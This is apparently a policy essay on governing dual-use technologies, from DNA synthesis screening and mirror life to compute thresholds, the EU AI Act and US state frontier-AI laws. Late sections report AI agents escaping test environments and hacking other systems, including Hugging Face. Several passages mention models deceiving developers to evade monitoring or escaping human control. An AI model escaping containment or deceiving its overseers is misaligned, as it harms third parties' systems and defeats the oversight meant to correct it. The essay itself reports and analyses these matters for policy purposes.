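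No American law yet requires every supplier to screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological weapons, considers the system well designed but wants Congress to extend it to the whole market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that a future administration could rewrite the policy and that NIST's work depends on its budget. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would make screening a legal requirement. Members introduced the House bill on 31 August 2026 and sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote in November, and the group hoped to see a combined version passed early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

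Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. Large American suppliers want it because it would stop rivals from undercutting them. Researchers, security specialists and former White House officials asked for it in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Even AEI, the think tank that published the case against government vetting of AI models, published *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, which praises a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would bind everyone selling to American customers and subject suppliers to audits and adversarial tests. AEI's two positions can be reconciled because DNA screening checks a narrow list of dangerous orders and lets the rest through quickly. A licence for a general-purpose AI model would instead hold up every use until officials had considered the worst ones.

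Support from established companies is also a reason for caution. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator, among the policy's risks. Standards that only large firms can afford would shut out new firms. Hopkins also suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers will have to meet them to sell to American buyers. In Britain, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers the "deliberate or accidental misuse" of synthetic DNA. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

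### Mirror life

Screening and licensing apply to things that people can already make. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in *Science* that nobody create "mirror" bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The scientists thought making one would take at least a decade.

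They feared that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check, would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. It might then infect people, animals and plants and spread without limit. In 1976 NIH had reassured the public by arguing that engineered bacteria would lose out to their natural rivals. The mirror-life warning reverses that argument and resembles Drexler's early fear of replicators that nothing in nature could eat. It carries more weight than the gray goo warnings because it came partly from the people best placed to build the organism. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the article's first author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

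The scientists asked funders to reject any project that aims to make a mirror organism, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because some could make long-lasting drugs that the body is slow to break down. This narrow proposal avoids much of what was wrong with Joy's plan to relinquish whole fields. Nobody sells mirror bacteria or has built a career on them, so a ban would disrupt little now but more later, as Collingridge would have predicted.

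Some scientists doubt the danger, arguing that a mirror organism could not digest most natural food and might starve outside a laboratory. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", the paper that warned of the danger, considers this objection and concludes that enough usable nutrients exist for some mirror bacteria to survive. Settling the question by experiment would require making a mirror organism.

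It is harder to decide which steps towards a mirror cell to ban. Some of them, such as building a mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins, would also help chemists make drugs. If the ban covers only the finished organism, researchers can legally come within a step of it, which was one of Reynolds's objections to a ban on assemblers. A ban on the earlier steps would stop useful chemistry because of a danger that may prove imaginary. Hostile governments can also learn from a public warning what to look into. The scientists who published the warning presumably judged that the idea could not be kept quiet in a field that publishes openly, and that most of the people able to do the work would listen.

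The United States has accepted the narrow version. A footnote in the July 2026 policy classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal money. Scientists disagree about whether the ban is premature, and as of September no government had passed a law against mirror life, 虎嗅网 reports.

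## Artificial intelligence, 2018–2024: how its risks were framed

Unlike the scientists who warned about mirror life, AI researchers could not name one thing that nobody should build, because people can use a program that recognises faces or writes text for whatever purpose they choose. Until 2018, most work on the social effects of AI dealt with unintended harm, such as biased decisions. Brundage and colleagues then wrote the first broad study of people using AI to do harm on purpose.

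### The 2018 report on malicious use

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) had 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covered only AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and it sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones, such as automated hacking, drones used as weapons, and propaganda tailored to each reader. The report predicted that AI would make attacks take less work, so more people could carry them out. For example, tricking a particular person into giving up a password requires researching that person and writing a convincing message. Criminals used to have to choose between sending many crude messages and a few good ones, but with AI they can send many good ones.

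Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should alert the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual use, such as computer security.
- A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

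None of these was a rule, but the report also listed more specific ideas for further study. One was "central access", in which customers use a model over the internet without receiving its code, so that the provider can limit how fast they use it and ban misuse in its terms. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way in 2020, for both safety and commercial reasons, and other companies followed. The report had already noted that users might copy a model by collecting its answers, and that providers would gain a great deal of power. Some people at the workshop considered such concentration of power the biggest threat from AI, but the report left it out because its subject was direct attacks.

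### The comparison with cryptography

In their report, Brundage and colleagues noted that AI has much in common with cryptography. Both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments might therefore try to control AI as they had controlled encryption, but Brundage and colleagues thought this might be "a path we should avoid".

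Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only versions with short keys, and in 1995 a researcher in France broke one of these in eight days. Opponents of the rules legally exported the source code of a strong encryption program by printing it in a book. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, but the weakened ciphers stayed in much internet software. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force some websites to use them.

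The United States also briefly tried to control exports of AI models, as it had with encryption software. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that required export licences for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Export controls on AI chips, which began in 2022, have lasted longer. Chips are physical objects that few factories can make, so governments can restrict their supply in a way they never could with encryption software. The 2018 report had suggested studying whether governments could monitor computing hardware as they monitor nuclear material.

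### The structural objection

By early 2019 analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so people ask how to make the engineer more careful or how to stop or deter the attacker. They argued that in many situations the risk would be about the same whatever the engineer or attacker did. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

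Their main example was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Such a war could start without a malfunction, a malicious user or an autonomous weapon. Competition, in turn, affects how carefully people build AI, as it did before the Uber crash. Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but no authority can do so between rival armies, and each may adopt a risky system because it expects the other to.

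This objection is a strong guide to where to look for remedies, but it is less useful for classifying events, since most disasters involve some mixture of bad incentives, carelessness and ill will. In an online debate titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A company might well prefer to have its failures described as structural for that reason.

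The same researcher could use different framings. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with 25 others, later co-wrote a policy paper on unintended failures. That paper, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), stressed how unpredictably AI can fail inside cars, power plants and weapons. Others continued to borrow from biology. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) adapted the seven categories of worrying biological research to language models, which are AI systems that produce text. It replaced research that disrupts immunity with the development of models that outpace watermarks and other tools for detecting artificial text.

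That translation is strained because a laboratory can measure whether a virus resists a vaccine, but whether a paragraph does harm depends heavily on who reads it and why, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis recognise. They also value the biological framework partly as a symbol that would make politicians take AI seriously, but it could do that without catching dangerous research.

### The 2023 proposal for frontier models

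OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. Unlike the biologists who paused their work in 1974, the AI companies were competing for customers and investors.

In July 2023 a group of 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a plan for permanent rules. Two of them, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, had led the 2018 report. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models as highly capable general models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough. Dangerous abilities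 can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model already in use. Once someone publishes or steals a model, its abilities can spread widely.

The plan had three parts:

- **Standards.** Experts would write safety standards. As a start, developers would assess a model's dangers before release, let outsiders examine it, base the decision to release on the results, and keep watching for new problems afterwards.
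- **Registration and reporting.** Developers would tell the government what they were building, so that officials could follow the technology.
- **Enforcement.** Developers might begin by regulating themselves, but the government would eventually need ways to make them comply. A regulator could punish violations, or developers could need a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to train one.

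Critics said that licensing would entrench the large companies, one of which had already asked for it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, answered the July proposal in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. He said a rule demanding such a guarantee would leave the full technology to governments and a few companies, while everyone else would get restricted versions. He preferred to regulate harmful uses.

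Altman's support for licensing is weak evidence of whether it is a good idea, since companies sometimes favour sound rules that also suit them, as large DNA suppliers do with screening. The effect on competition depends mainly on which developers need a licence. A developer that can spend tens of millions on training one model can probably afford an assessment, and Altman wanted to spare small companies. Howard's argument is harder to answer for developers who let anyone download their models' weights. These developers cannot monitor how people use a model or withdraw it after release, so a licence that required either would in effect ban open release, even for rich developers. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the risk that companies would capture the regulator. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a general licence to train or release a frontier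 model.

### "Dual-use foundation models" in American law

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of 30 October 2023 turned part of this thinking into a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), learns from broad data, suits many purposes, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still counts, because someone might remove them.

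Developers of these models had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more exact definition, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second had to report them too. At that speed, a cluster would need a little under 12 days to carry out 10^26 operations.

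The order's opening paragraph warns that irresponsible use of AI could "displace and disempower workers" and stifle competition. But the order gave workers only studies and advice: a report on the labour market, another on whether existing programmes could help people who lost their jobs to AI, and best practices for employers.

The president's legal powers explain this difference at least as well as the security framing does. He made reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industries needed for national defence. No comparable law let him order companies to compensate the people they displaced, and only Congress could fund much more aid.

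President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but never finished it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on "covered frontier models", which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, still treats advanced systems as potential dual-use tools. It relies on voluntary cooperation rather than a reporting duty, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. California's 2025 law on frontier developers also uses the revoked order's 10^26 threshold.

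### How the EU's product law acquired "systemic risk"

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains that the proposal classed AI systems by their intended purpose. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside approval, or if it served a listed purpose affecting people's rights, such as hiring. Developers would have to show that a high-risk system met the requirements before selling it. This approach suited software that reads X-rays, but a model that can write both letters and computer viruses has no single intended purpose.

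The member states and the European Parliament therefore added new categories. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) attributes both additions to the "ChatGPT frenzy". This explanation fits the Parliament, which voted for rules on "foundation models" in June 2023. It fits the member states less well, because they agreed on their text about "general purpose AI" only six days after ChatGPT came out, and the idea had been in drafts for a year.

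In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding EU rules on general-purpose AI models with codes of conduct, arguing that Europe should regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. France and Germany also had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that wanted light rules. In December, negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

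Regulating only uses was a real alternative, but its defeat is weak evidence that framing decided the matter. The governments that favored it had companies to protect, and their argument would have suited those companies whatever anyone believed about the danger. The American order may have influenced the form of the compromise reached six weeks later, because the order had used training computation to identify the riskiest models.

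The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), is broad. It covers a significant effect on the EU market because of a model's reach, and actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or "the society as a whole". One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mentions major accidents and "public and economic security". The European Commission gives narrower examples: help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. The code of practice that companies may follow to show compliance singles out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Job losses could fit the Act's wording, but no one has required companies to assess them.

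| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Dual-use foundation model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Over 10^25 operations |
| Main duty | Report plans, security and test results | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force |

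The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later.

### Working out which side of the line a model falls on

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations while the model makes a prediction, and in roughly four more while the training program works out how to correct it. This gives a rule of thumb:

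*training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

*6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations*

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters. Meta put its training at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the European threshold and more than a third of the American one. With 15 trillion training tokens, a developer would have needed a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold.

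Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations creates only a presumption that it poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold and must adjust the threshold as technology changes. It was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model above the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

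### What a computation threshold misses

Regulators favor computation as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can roughly check it from the size of the model and its data. But developers keep getting better performance from the same amount of computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take an eighth as much in two years, well below the European threshold. The IAEA does not have this problem with plutonium, because the amount needed for a bomb changes slowly.

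The EU law does not settle whether the threshold should rise as AI models improve. The European Commission describes systemic risk as coming mainly from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", which suggests that it should. Raising it keeps the number of regulated companies small. But if a model can help somebody make a weapon in 2024, an equally capable model can do so in 2028, when it is no longer advanced. Better defences might justify relaxing the rules by then, but the model's age alone would not.

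Specialised models are another gap in the rules. The largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, roughly ten times the American threshold for models trained on biological data but only a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that such a model could make it easier to develop biological weapons, but finds that the wording of the European AI Act and the Commission's guidelines currently prevent it from being classified as having systemic risk. The guidelines refer to models that generate language, or that make images or video from text, while ESM3 generates proteins. The separate biological threshold was one of the better features of the American order, but it ended when the order did.

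Training computation is also a poor measure of what happens after training. According to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it includes the computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as for the main training run, but a model can also solve harder problems if its user lets it compute for longer on each answer. The European Commission accepts that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

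A company may also keep a model to itself. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act covers only models on the EU market and excludes those used for research and development before they go on sale. An accident or theft could happen before a model is sold.

Computation is close to useless as a measure of a model's potential for economic disruption. A cheap model that every call centre adopts may displace more workers than the largest model in the world. Computation works best as a filter for deciding which developers to examine first, and it needs other tests alongside it.

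### The nuclear analogy

Rules that require developers to report large computing clusters resemble uranium accounting, and many researchers have made the comparison deliberately. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the analogy say that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and built by private companies, and that experts disagree about its dangers. The review argues that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely similar. It can supply concepts for thinking about rivalry, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

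The warnings are the most convincing part. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the researchers reviewed, notes that Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, counting on secrecy to give them enough of a lead to finish the research. Another work in the review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. If so, a similar treaty on AI may have to wait until the leading countries see restraint as in their own interest.

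The review's selection criteria partly explain its defence of the analogy. The review excluded works that discuss the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI. People who think nuclear history is irrelevant to AI policy are unlikely to have written the kind of study it included.

The choice of analogy also affects which remedies come to mind. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier computing. The nuclear comparison leads him to audits, incident reports and export controls. He comes to retraining, wage insurance and competition policy only when he turns to the Industrial Revolution. A government that compares AI mainly with nuclear technology could easily overlook these economic measures, though Makrehchi shows that one person can use several comparisons.

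### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other harms

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics said such talk distracted people from harm already happening. *Nature* made this criticism in a June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

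*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, examined how the framing of AI's risks affected public concern. After publishing their analysis plans, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

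This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that members of the public have a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about governments, because legislatures have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets, while a survey participant can be very worried about everything. The experiments also measured the response to a few headlines, while the critics were worried about years of coverage and lobbying.

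The British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is a better test of whether concern about some AI risks crowded out concern about others. The summit focused on frontier models, and just before it opened, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the people most affected by AI, including workers. But it also commissioned a scientific report that treated the labour market as a separate topic.

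### The categories of the International AI Safety Report

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. Experts from around the world write it, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international bodies. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Both full editions divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups.

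| Group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market, global research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market, human autonomy |

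The third group, systemic risks, largely addresses the 2019 objection because it covers harm from AI that works as intended. The name can confuse readers, though, because "systemic risk" has a different meaning in European law. Under the AI Act, a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon poses a systemic risk, while the International AI Safety Report classifies the same danger as malicious use.

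The 2026 edition is narrower because its authors chose to focus on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer has a separate section on market concentration, though it still has one on the labour market. The report describes evidence and reviews methods for managing risk, but does not recommend policies. Most of these methods involve testing models, building in safeguards and monitoring use, which would not help a translator whose customers had switched to a model that worked perfectly.

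## Artificial intelligence, 2025–2026: disclosure, audits and licensing

In 2023 OpenAI asked governments to license powerful AI models, but the American laws that followed were milder. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a growing agreement that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds one. Three US states have passed laws requiring these frameworks. The European Union has gone further by giving officials the power to inspect models and take them off the market.

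### California: a company's own promises become binding

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers who failed to take reasonable care against catastrophes. He asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a less strict law that drew on their report. That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

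It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the revoked federal order of 2023. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, including how far outsiders took part;
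- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

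SB 53's main effect is to turn soft law into hard law, because a company can now be fined for ignoring its own framework. The law does not set a safety standard or let officials stop a release. Letting developers write their own frameworks draws on their knowledge, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, defends the approach as a way out of what is essentially Collingridge's dilemma, because the first law should produce evidence for later ones.

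The evidence SB 53 produces will have gaps. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A thousand separate cyberattacks costing $10 million each would do $10 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold.

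The definition of an incident is narrower still. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign government stole a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California. The main exception to the injury requirement is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Experience in aviation and nuclear power shows that reports of small failures are usually the most useful, and California's system will miss many of these failures.

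In the findings of SB 53, the legislature names two of the three harms, "malicious uses and malfunctions". Economic disruption falls outside the law because a model that puts translators out of work does not damage property. The law's only economic measure is a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and the planning itself depends on later funding.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher law in 2025 and then weakened it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. It also adopted California's revenue test. The amended version, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's definitions word for word,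 including the narrow definition of an incident.

New York's act differs in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. And a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, about one minute's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. This is registration rather than licensing, because the act gives officials no power to turn a company away for having a dangerous model.

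Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

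The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with the accountants who approved its misleading books. But an auditor with access to internal records could find that a company skipped a test it had promised, which outsiders could not learn from its website.

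| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | General-purpose models; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
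| Outside check | Company describes any it uses | Company describes any it uses | Annual audit | Commission may evaluate the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Harms reached | Large accidents and abuse | Large accidents and abuse | Large accidents and abuse | Accidents and abuse; economic harm in theory |

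All three states acted against the wishes of the federal administration, which wanted a single, light national policy. Congress had declined to help the administration in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may ask for access to the source code. It can then tell the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

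Europe therefore has a power that none of the three states has, but it does not have a licensing system, because a company can release a model without waiting for approval. Companies that follow the voluntary code of practice must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten.

Europe's maximum fine is also much larger than New York's. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, while New York's maximum for a first violation would be $1 million, or 0.002 percent of turnover. A fine that small will not change a decision about a model worth billions, though it can still matter if it embarrasses the company in front of customers or investors.

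### A restricted release and some escapes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but declined to sell it to the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

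No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos back. Doing so was responsible, and fairly effective if defenders used the two months well. It also meant that a private company decided whose software would be protected first.

The announcement had more influence on policy in Washington than years of warnings. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to the announcement, above all among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI. The state laws list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted three months after the announcement, adds cyber weapons to the list. The announcement seems to have been enough to add this harm, whether or not anyone had framed it in advance.

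The second shock was a series of accidents. During the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit under California's computer-crime law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own.

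These cases do not fit neatly into the usual categories of accident and deliberate abuse. They were accidents in that nobody at the companies intended a break-in, much as nobody intends a germ to escape from a laboratory. But Hugging Face needed the same defences as against a criminal, because a hacking agent looks for weak points as a human attacker does. The biologists' guidelines of 1976 specified how much containment each kind of experiment needed, whereas the state AI laws require developers to describe how they manage internal risks but let them decide how much containment to use.

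Reporting rules might not have covered the escapes either. If nobody was hurt, California's definition would cover such a break-in only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes or the damage was catastrophic. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a federal draft published in June dropped the requirement of actual harm, so it would provide much better early warnings.

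By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think it lacks the power to do so, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the world's strongest enforcement powers over AI don't cover the stage at which these accidents happened. The exemption made sense when lawmakers assumed that a product could do no harm before it was sold.

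### Washington: reviews, a pledge and some dates

President Trump's order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Roll Call reported. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence, but the reviews may be hard to refuse. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, remark that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill on chips, power and exports has good reasons to wait for its answer before releasing a model. Such informal approval is quick to set up, but it has no published criteria and no way to appeal an unfair decision.

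In late September, after a meeting with Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems, outside assessment, and a committee of independent directors to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it.

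The commitment had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after another meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house rules for those safeguards and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to them |

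The dates are an improvement because people can now see who has broken a promise. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, and the companies can still withdraw without penalty. The EPA's voluntary nanomaterials programme of 2008 is a discouraging precedent, as it drew very few safety studies. The AI pledge has an advantage over that programme because there are only six companies to watch and the president has put his name to it.

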